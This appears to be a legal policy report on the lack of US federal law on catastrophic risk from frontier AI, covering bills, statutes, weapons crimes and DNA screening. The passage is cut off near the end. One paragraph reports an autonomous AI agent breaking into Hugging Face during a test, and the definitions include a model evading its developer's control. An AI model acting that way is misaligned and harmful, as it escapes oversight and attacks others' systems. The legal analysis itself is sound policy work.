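# The absence of US federal law on catastrophic risk from advanced AI

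## What is a catastrophic AI risk, and what would a law against it do?

The United States has no federal statute whose purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. "Advanced" AI here means the general-purpose models that a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train at great expense. The feared catastrophes include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a destructive cyberattack without human supervision. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the subject, and members of Congress have introduced bills. In November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* that it expected the incoming Congress to press for safety rules on these models, but that the scope and timing of any law were uncertain.

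The claim that the US has no federal law on catastrophic AI risk would be false if even one federal statute in force required the companies that build advanced models to assess, reduce or report the danger of a catastrophe. Many laws touch AI without meeting that test. The annual defence bill is worth monitoring because it has passed every year for half a century and Congress attaches other measures to it. As of 4 December 2026, the AI measures headed for the bill would restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They would not require an American company that trained a dangerous model on its own chips to give the government a risk assessment. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so the claim holds as of that date and needs checking after it.

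### The definition, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a usable definition of "catastrophic." Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that Trahan was reworking it. The new text is not out, but the July definition is still worth studying because the main state laws use much the same one.

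Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Because the definition covers risk, it can be met before anyone is hurt. The risk can arise from "development, storage, use, or deployment", so the definition can apply to a model that the company never releases. The model need only contribute materially, so the definition can still be met if a person also helps cause the harm.

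Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths are enough. Property includes intangible property but not "the loss of value of equity", so a panic that wiped a trillion dollars off share prices would add nothing towards the billion-dollar threshold. The definition has no higher tier, so a plausible route to 60 serious injuries falls in the same category as a plausible route to human extinction.

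Size alone does not suffice, because the model must also do one of these things in the incident:

- give assistance that is not publicly available in the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it;
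- evade the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition refers to conduct that would be a crime if a person committed it, a court doesn't have to decide whether software can form criminal intent. The definition also requires that human oversight be missing. Oddly, this seems to exclude a billion-dollar fraud in which a thief directs a model at every step, unless the model also helped with a cyber weapon.

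Three exclusions narrow the definition further. Information does not count if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as another source, but not a rival's chatbot. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. This last exclusion seems to add little, because the definition already requires material contribution.

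All of this applies only to a frontier model, defined as one whose training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. (The printed bill has "10✖26", evidently a misprint, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives 10^26.) A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days. The threshold has become something of a convention, and a Utah bill that died this year also used it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

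Computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. The bill would let a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, raise the threshold in response to such advances, but not lower it. If a model trained with 10^25 operations could help with a pathogen, Congress would have to lower the threshold to cover it.

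Suppose a small group is stuck on a step in growing a pathogen, a frontier model supplies a technique that no public source describes, and the group's single release of the pathogen leaves 200 people seriously ill. This meets every element of the definition of a catastrophic risk. If the developer's own tests had already shown that the model could supply such a technique, the catastrophic risk existed from the day of those tests.

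Suppose that a model with millions of users worsens delusions in a small fraction of them, and that 500 die over three years. The definition would not cover these deaths, even though the toll is ten times the threshold, because each death is a separate incident and the model has not helped with a weapon, done anything that would count as one of the listed crimes, or escaped anyone's control. It is less clear whether the definition covers unsupervised AI agents that defraud 100,000 people of $20,000 each. The total is $2 billion, and the bill expressly covers theft by false pretense. But the bill does not define "incident", so the answer depends on whether one campaign counts as one incident or 100,000.

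According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, in a breach that began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. An unsupervised cyberattack is the kind of conduct that can count as a catastrophe, but it does not qualify without 51 casualties or a billion dollars in losses. The Hugging Face breach would more likely be a "critical safety incident", a separate category in the FRONTIER Act that includes loss of control of a model, regardless of how much harm it causes.

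### Six jobs for a safety law

A definition has no legal effect until a law attaches duties or powers to it. Such a law can do six things, and a legislature can enact some without the others.

1. Require developers to assess catastrophic risk and mitigate it. This needs a standard for how much risk may remain. In the FRONTIER Act, mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On that standard a very useful model may be a fairly dangerous one.
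2. Require disclosure. Developers publish a safety framework (their written account of how they assess and reduce the risk) and the results of their tests. On its own, a disclosure rule leaves a company free to publish a weak plan and follow it.
3. Require incident reports, so that the government learns of stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of a loss of control while there is still time to act.
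4. Provide outside checks. An auditor can test whether a company kept to its plan, or whether the plan was any good. A company can pass the one test and fail the other.
5. Give someone the power to stop a model, whether by blocking its release or by ordering its developer to suspend it.
6. Assign liability, that is, settle who pays when harm occurs. The prospect of paying may also make a company careful beforehand, though the effect weakens where the damage would exceed anything the company could pay.

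The last two jobs are the most contentious, and there has been a federal proposal for both. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models. The count of six is debatable, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares an earlier House draft from June with the state laws, lists whistleblower protection as a separate provision. It fits reasonably well under incident reports, because employees who are safe from retaliation are one source of news about incidents.

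American law does all six jobs for nuclear power. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a commercial reactor, and to get one it must submit an analysis of how the plant could fail and what would contain the failure. Much of that file is public. Operators must report emergencies to the commission within an hour, resident inspectors work at the plants, and the commission can order a shutdown. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settles in advance who pays for an accident and up to what limit. Licensing of this kind depends on examiners knowing what to examine, which is doubtful for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and a system of certified assessors among the things that do not yet exist. A licensing authority for frontier models would at first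 have little agreed basis for granting or refusing a licence.

### Who can make a rule, and who can undo it

How long a rule that does any of these jobs lasts depends on its legal form. A statute is an act that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house passes over a veto. It can impose duties on private companies and penalize violations. Only a later statute can repeal it, though a court can refuse to enforce it if it finds the statute unconstitutional.

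A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under authority from a statute, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments. The agency can withdraw the rule by the same procedure. Congress can override it, and a court can set it aside if the agency exceeded its authority or reasoned badly. Passing a statute may therefore not settle everything the law requires. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave the minimum content of safety frameworks to regulations due 180 days after enactment.

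An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but it cannot create a duty for a private company unless the Constitution or a statute supplies the authority. The next president can revoke it with a signature. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models in June 2026. A voluntary agreement is weaker still, because either side can withdraw and a court usually cannot enforce it unless it forms part of a contract.

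The same differences apply when Washington tries to displace state law. For a year the main attempts were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", in the words of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The December 2025 order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it could not repeal those laws. In its proposed statement, the Federal Trade Commission says existing federal law already overrides any state AI law that conflicts with it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law. At the end of November it was still unclear whether a court would rule on the commission's theory before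 Congress wrote a statute.

### The vocabulary of preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can order it expressly, or it can follow from a conflict, as when a company cannot obey both laws. At a panel discussion, Butler argued that ordinary conflict preemption could settle direct disagreements between state and federal law if the federal statute were strong enough (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

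Bare preemption is a federal bar on state AI laws without federal safety rules. Even a bill that promises such rules can amount to bare preemption for a time, because the bar can take effect immediately while the rules take years to write. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of this gap.

Floor preemption displaces state laws that are weaker than the federal law and leaves stronger ones in force. Trahan's outline of 19 November takes this approach, whereas the July text would bar new state duties on the subjects it covers, even stricter ones. One difficulty with floor preemption is that someone must decide which of two differently designed laws is more protective.

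A generally applicable law, such as the law of negligence or fraud, covers everyone and does not single out AI. Bills that preempt state AI laws may leave such laws in place. The FRONTIER Act expressly does so, provided the law does "not target artificial intelligence developers".

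## What do the federal statutes on AI require?

Most federal statutes that deal with AI by name impose duties on federal agencies. A few bind private parties, such as platforms that host sexual images and investors in Chinese technology. No AI statute in force on 4 December 2026 does any of the six jobs of a safety law for all companies that train frontier models. The nearest thing to an exception is a set of security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys, which a company can avoid by not selling to the Pentagon.

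Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 has happened inside the annual defence bill. This partly explains whom the laws bind, because the armed services committees write the bill and most naturally give orders to the Defense Department.

### Research and the government's own use of AI

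The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is a division of the defence act for fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The Act coordinates federal research on AI and sets up a committee of outside advisers. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act describes AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That covers a film recommender as well as a frontier model. The definition has no threshold for computing power or danger, and the Act didn't need one because it placed no requirements on AI companies.

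The Act also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to write a voluntary risk management framework for AI. A frontier developer can adopt all, part or none of it without breaking any law.

Other statutes cover federal agencies' own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the White House budget office to issue guidance to agencies on using AI. The AI Training Act of 2022 requires training on AI for federal staff who buy it. The Advancing American AI Act, also of 2022, requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. These laws affect frontier developers only as suppliers to the government. An inventory might list a department's use of a chatbot to summarize documents, but it would not show whether the underlying model could help someone grow a pathogen.

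### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress can bind private companies over a specific AI harm, as it did in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. In June 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed dozens of AI bills but no other enacted law, though it is selective and leaves out the defence acts.

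Even this Act puts its duties on the publisher and the platform. If someone makes a fake nude image with an AI image generator and posts it on a social network, the poster has committed a crime, and the network has 48 hours to remove the image after the victim complains. The company that trained the image generator has no duty under the Act unless it also runs the network.

A law on catastrophic risk could copy some of this design, since it too needs a named party, a clear duty, a deadline and an enforcement agency. But it would need a different trigger. The removal duty begins when a victim gives notice, which works for an image because the damage grows the longer it stays up. Notice would come too late after the release of a pathogen, so the duty has to fall on someone who can act before anyone is hurt.

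### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as Title LXXIII of Division G of the defence act for fiscal 2023 (Public Law 117-263). Most of it is now in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. An AI-assisted attack that left 200 people seriously ill would fall far short of either definition, though it would be well over the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50.

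The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden changes to the climate, but not AI by name. The closest phrase is "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", so the Act counts as an AI statute only because the government has applied it to AI.

It gives the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency a sequence of tasks:

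1. They coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from across the government, including the national security adviser, the FBI and NASA.
2. The Secretary reports the results to four congressional committees. Under section 823 of the Code, the first report was due within a year of 23 December 2022, and another is due every ten years after that. Each must contain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences.
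3. The government adds an annex on catastrophic incidents to its emergency plans. Within a year of that, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, the emergency agency must lead an exercise to test the strategy.

*Senate Report 117-254*, on an earlier version of the bill, suggests that the planning was for emergency management. It describes relief during periods of heightened tension or after a catastrophe, and partnerships with allies to supply relief goods. Such plans would be much the same whether a volcano or an AI system had caused the disaster.

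The RAND Corporation, a research institute that runs an analysis centre for the Department of Homeland Security, wrote the first assessment in 2024. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, lists the six risks the assessment covers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. He writes that Congress asked for these six, but the Code refers to emerging technologies more broadly, so AI appears to have been chosen later as the technology to study. The assessment groups AI with nuclear war as a subject for federal study, but this doesn't mean an AI catastrophe was found to be likely, since supervolcanoes are also on the list.

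Study alone is a weaker response to AI than to supervolcanoes. The government can do little about a supervolcano beyond estimating the danger and preparing for the aftermath, but the developer of a frontier model can test it, guard it or decline to release it. The Act does not require developers to do any of these things. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Construction* (2023), the Act cannot be read to give the Secretary new authority, "except to coordinate and facilitate the development of the assessments and reports".

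Suppose the Secretary wants to estimate the chance that AI will help someone cause a pandemic, and the best evidence is a developer's unpublished test results. The Act lets the Secretary consult "other stakeholders", which could include the developer. But the developer could refuse to share the results, and the Act provides no subpoena power and no penalty for refusing. If the results showed that the model was dangerous, the developer would have no duty under the Act to fix it or tell anyone.

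A study can still lead to a law, and the Act asks for recommendations to Congress. But section 823 calls for recommendations for legislation "to support the evaluation and assessment" of the risk, which is narrower than reducing it. Even a report that recommended licensing frontier models would not bind developers until Congress passed another statute. The next report isn't due until December 2033, an interval better suited to slow-changing risks such as asteroid impacts than to AI.

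### The defence act for fiscal 2026

Congress came closer to addressing frontier AI in the defence act for fiscal 2026, Public Law 119-60, which became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes them section by section. Nearly all concern AI that the military or the intelligence agencies build, buy or use.

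Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to deal with advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Act does not define AGI, though Kraus notes that an earlier version described it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee must forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries are doing with it, and write a policy for evaluating such systems and reducing their risks. A frontier safety law would address some of the same issues, but this policy is for the Defense Department. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classes the section as applying mainly to government.

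The committee may not accomplish much even there. The Act gives it no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The department was supposed to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it had. They add that this need not be alarming, because the department has no duty to announce it.

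Section 1533 comes closer to requiring tests of actual models. It requires the Defense Department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027, and to assess all the major AI systems it uses by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used solely for research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The section is also a limited check on developers, because the department would be testing as a customer. A developer might lose a contract over a bad result, but the result would not stop it from selling the same model to everyone else.

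Of these provisions, section 1513 has the strongest claim to being frontier regulation. It requires the department to set security standards for AI against dangers such as insider threats, data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data) and tampering, and to apply them to contractors that develop or host AI. A frontier developer with a Pentagon contract could therefore have a binding duty to protect its models. If that protection also prevented the theft of a dangerous model's weights, it would help mitigate catastrophic risk.

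But the standards exist to protect the department, and the department must weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI down. According to the Pentagon's AI strategy, which Kraus quotes, moving too slowly is a worse risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. He suspects that the department may apply the Act's assessment framework less cautiously than its wording implies, and it could do the same with the security standards.

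Section 6601 also directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, but developers do not have to follow it.

The same defence act does bind private parties through its Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which restricts American investment in sensitive technologies linked to China and other "countries of concern". Earlier Treasury regulations, which remain in place, ban some investments in AI systems trained above set amounts of computing power and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. The new Act gives the Treasury clear statutory authority to modify those rules. An American investor may therefore have to notify the federal government of a stake in a large Chinese model, but none of these statutes requires an American company to report a larger model of its own. Congress evidently does not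 regard notification rules based on computing power as unworkable, but it has so far used them only against a foreign rival and not to address domestic danger.

### The unfinished defence act for fiscal 2027

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 had not passed as of 4 December 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a 50–46 vote fell short of the support needed to begin debating that chamber's version. Committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the bills expire and Democratic committee chairs start again.

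Three chip bills are set to go into the final text, after the last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December. Eastland describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent overseas.
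- The Match Act would tighten limits on chip-making equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies, and the administration would then extend the controls to foreign companies.

Published accounts differ on the first of these. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues say the draft that circulated in November would make the ban permanent. Either version would add to existing export controls and bind companies that sell chips. It might reduce catastrophic risk somewhat by slowing a Chinese developer whose models are dangerous.

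The reported measures include no safety duties for frontier developers. An early text from the House Armed Services Committee includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI, according to a September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Such an exemption could make it easier for companies to cooperate, perhaps on safety, but would not require them to.

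Preemption of state AI laws is harder to rule out. In July, Basumallik and colleagues thought the bill might include another attempt at it, after negotiators dropped one from the previous year's bill shortly before it passed. Eastland's account of the final package mentions no such clause, but nobody outside the negotiations can be sure until the text is public.

On 1 December Congress gave final approval to another bill, an overhaul of federal permits, and sent it to the president. Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk* reports that it would require data centres to disclose their energy use to the Energy Department and make their developers pay for grid upgrades. If the president signs it, federal law will still not require reports on whether the models trained in those data centres are dangerous.

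### The statutes side by side

The last column of the table gives the part of a safety law's work that each statute does for a private frontier developer.

| Statute | Party bound | Duty | Job done |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Federal agencies | Coordinate AI research; write a voluntary risk framework | None |
| AI in Government Act of 2020; AI Training Act and Advancing American AI Act, both of 2022 | Federal agencies | Issue guidance, train staff and keep inventories of AI uses | None |
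| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 | Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency | Assess global catastrophic risk, report every ten years and plan for disasters | None |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 | People who publish sexual images; platforms | Do not publish without consent; remove within 48 hours of notice | None |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026, sections 1533 and 1535 | Defense Department | Assess the AI it uses; plan for advanced AI | None |
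| Defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1513 | Defense Department and, through contracts, its AI suppliers | Set and meet security standards | Part of mitigation, for suppliers only |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026, outbound investment rules | American investors | Avoid or notify certain investments linked to countries of concern | None |
| Defence bill for fiscal 2027 (not enacted; chip measures as reported) | Sellers of chips and chip-making equipment | Restrict sales to China; track exported chips | None |

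## Which federal laws reach an AI-assisted weapon?

Federal law makes it a serious crime to build or use a weapon of mass destruction, with or without AI. It also restricts who may handle certain pathogens and nuclear materials. But these laws apply mainly to people who mean to cause harm or who handle the dangerous material, and the developer of a general-purpose model usually does neither. A developer could discover that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking any of these laws.

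### The weapons crimes

The main offences are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The table omits some variants, such as theft of nuclear material.

| Section | Act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 175, biological weapons | Develop, produce, acquire, transfer or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or assist a foreign state or organization to do so | Knowingly |
| 229, chemical weapons | Develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or assist any person to do so | Knowingly |
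| 831, nuclear materials | Possess, use or transfer nuclear material without authority, where this causes death, serious injury or substantial damage, or is likely to | Intentionally; for harm that has already happened, also knowingly causing it |
| 832(a), weapons programmes | Take part in or support a weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power" | Willfully for taking part; knowingly for support |
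| 832(c), radiological weapons | Develop, possess, use or threaten to use a radiological weapon without authority | None stated |
| 2332a, weapons of mass destruction | Use, or threaten, attempt or conspire to use, such a weapon without authority | None stated, though attempt and conspiracy require intent |
| 842(p), weapons information | Teach someone to make or use such a weapon, or distribute information about it | Intent that the information serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends this |

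Most of these crimes carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and sections 229 and 2332a allow the death penalty if the weapon kills someone. Attempts and conspiracies are generally crimes too, so the police can arrest someone who is trying to grow a pathogen before anyone falls ill. Section 175 also has a lesser offence, with up to ten years in prison, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. For this offence, prosecutors don't have to prove a plan to attack anyone.

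For a developer, the wording on assistance matters most. Section 175 covers someone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization", which seems to leave out help to a lone individual. The chemical weapons section of the U.S. Code is wider because it covers knowing assistance "in any way" to "any person". The difference may be an accident of drafting, since Congress wrote the two sections eight years apart to carry out different treaties. Prosecutors could fill much of the gap with the general law on aiding and abetting, but they would have to show that the helper meant the crime to succeed.

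Section 832(a) bans support for weapons programmes only if they belong to a "foreign terrorist power". The 2022 edition of the U.S. Code defines that as a terrorist organization or state sponsor of terrorism that the government has formally designated. Helping an American who is making a weapon alone would fall outside section 832(a), although the maker could be guilty under section 175 or 2332a.

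Section 842(p) comes closest to describing what a chatbot does, because it concerns information rather than materials. It can apply to a company, since the chapter's definition of "person" includes corporations. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the offender must either intend the information to be used for a violent federal crime or know that the recipient intends to use it that way. A chemistry lecturer who explains how nerve agents work commits no crime if she doesn't know that one of her students is planning an attack, and a developer with millions of users has much the same defence.

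The defence is weaker if the user reveals his plan, for example by telling the chatbot that he wants to poison a crowd, and it gives him useful instructions. If an employee has read the conversation and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew about the plan. According to an abridged Congressional Research Service account, prosecutors can also treat giving such instructions as conspiracy or aiding and abetting. If no employee has read the conversation, the case may depend on whether the model's processing of a message counts as the company's knowledge. The subsection, which Congress wrote in 1999, does not settle this question.

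### Controls on materials and information

Other laws control dangerous things before anyone misuses them. The chapter of the U.S. Code that contains section 842(p) requires explosives dealers to hold a federal licence, keep records of buyers, and report a theft within 24 hours of discovering it. The federal weapons laws do not require an AI developer to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

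After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress strengthened the government's power to control listed pathogens and toxins. The resulting Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use and transfer them. A supplier commits a crime by transferring a listed agent to someone it knows, or has "reasonable cause to believe", lacks the required registration. A supplier who ignores obvious warning signs can therefore be guilty without actually knowing that the recipient is unregistered. But the program covers only the agents themselves, so a developer whose model only describes one does not need to register.

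The statute behind the programme also requires the health department to set safeguards that keep listed agents from terrorists and other criminals. On a very broad reading, those safeguards might include rules for AI models, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while President Biden's AI order was in force, finds this unlikely. The department appears to take a much narrower view of its powers, and a court would probably hold that licensing models requires further authority from Congress.

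Nuclear weapons law is unusual because it controls knowledge as well as material. The Atomic Energy Act covers "Restricted Data", which includes data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. It prohibits disclosing such data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a sufficiently advanced model might work out Restricted Data from public information. The government can ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. In 1979 it obtained a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. An attempt to block an AI model under the Act would raise the same free-speech objection as that case. The government might also struggle to show beforehand that the developer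 had reason to expect a harmful use.

Export rules cover technical data and software as well as goods. An exporter needs a licence if it knows or has reason to suspect that an item will go into a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Showing controlled data to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. However, the rules generally exempt information available to the public without restriction, and they are poorly suited to cases where an American user asks an American chatbot for help. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, sees a related gap in the investment rules, where restrictions on transactions do not cover free downloads of open-source models because no transaction takes place.

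### Synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer with the right skills could use it to build a pathogen. Screening means checking what a customer has ordered and who they are before filling the order. The federal government has encouraged screening for 16 years but has not made it a general legal requirement.

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the first federal guidance on nucleic acid screening was a voluntary best practice issued in 2010. The government revised it in 2023, and Biden's AI order then led to a funding condition. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. Under the funding condition, laboratories that took federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop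 machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework.

This requirement applied to the buyer, not the seller. A privately funded laboratory could still buy from a company that did no screening, and the company would break no rule by selling.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework. In early September 2026, ASPR, a health department office, still promised an update on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* once a new version was available. Even the funding condition is therefore in doubt. According to the Center for Health Security's *FAQs*, the old framework also provided for a government group to review, before 13 October 2026, which sequences should count as dangerous. It is unclear whether that review will go ahead once the framework is replaced.

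Trump's order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days to deal with buyers who receive no federal money. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and asked for clearer authority from Congress to regulate DNA synthesis. Some lawyers think the health department could already require screening under the select agent statute, but it has not done so. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials were still calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

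### One weapon in five stages

Suppose an American company develops a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it, and a man with no laboratory training wants to make a biological weapon.

1. The company trains the model. The weapons crimes do not apply, because the company has no pathogen and no plan to get one. If it trained on secret nuclear data or material under export control, it could break the rules on those. Otherwise it needs no federal licence and has no federal duty to test whether the model could help with a weapon.

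2. The company runs such a test anyway and finds that the model can help a novice. It doesn't have to tell the government, fix the model or keep it off the market. But the result may matter later, as evidence of what the company knew. A company that never ran the test would have no such result in its files, so the law gives developers a slight reason not to look. Courts do sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though it would be hard to apply that doctrine to a company that merely skipped an optional test.

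3. The company releases the model. Nobody has yet been hurt, and the government could try to prevent the release. Section 177 of Title 18 allows it to sue for an injunction against conduct that section 175 prohibits, and it could argue that the release would knowingly assist the makers of biological weapons. The Institute for Law & AI finds no precedent for such a suit over a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and doubts that courts would accept that releasing it is "knowingly" assisting. The text of section 175 adds the difficulty that the man is neither a foreign state nor an organization. In any case, the government would first have to learn what the test had found. Export controls are another possible basis for stopping a release, with problems of their own.

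4. The man gets help from the model. Asking a question is not in itself a biological weapons offence. If he intends to make a weapon and takes a substantial step towards it, he is guilty of an attempt, and if he agrees with a friend to make one, both may be guilty of conspiracy. The company is at risk only if it knows what he is doing and helps him anyway. The federal weapons laws do not require it to look for users like him or to report one if it finds him.

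5. The man acts. He commits a crime under section 175 when he acquires the pathogen for use as a weapon, and a further crime under section 2332a when he tries to use it. Anyone who knowingly transferred a listed pathogen to him could be guilty as well. If he ordered DNA, it would have been largely up to the seller whether to screen the order. After an attack, investigators could look into the company, but proving a weapons crime would still require evidence about its state of mind. Computer crime and civil liability raise separate questions.

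Prosecutors can therefore charge the man with a federal crime before he hurts anyone, if the police find him. Federal law also applies to some of his suppliers. It does not require the company at any stage to test for the danger or to withhold the model because of it, although the company can commit a crime if it knowingly helps him.

### Is the developer the right target?

There is a good case for leaving the law this way. The man needs materials no matter who advises him. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether he learned what to buy from an American model, a foreign model or a university course, whereas a rule for American developers would affect only the first. The same explanation of how a virus works may help a vaccine researcher. Congress seems to have had this in mind when it passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which created section 175. Congress declared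 in the Act that it is not intended to "restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development".

Screening need not be a heavy burden either. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that a mandatory rule would mostly write into law what responsible companies already do. Companies that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. This argument supports controlling materials, and someone who accepts it could still want rules for models.

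The strength of the case against such rules depends partly on how much a model adds to what a novice can find online. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized laboratory trial, which appeared in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. They randomly chose which of them could use AI chatbots and which had only the internet.

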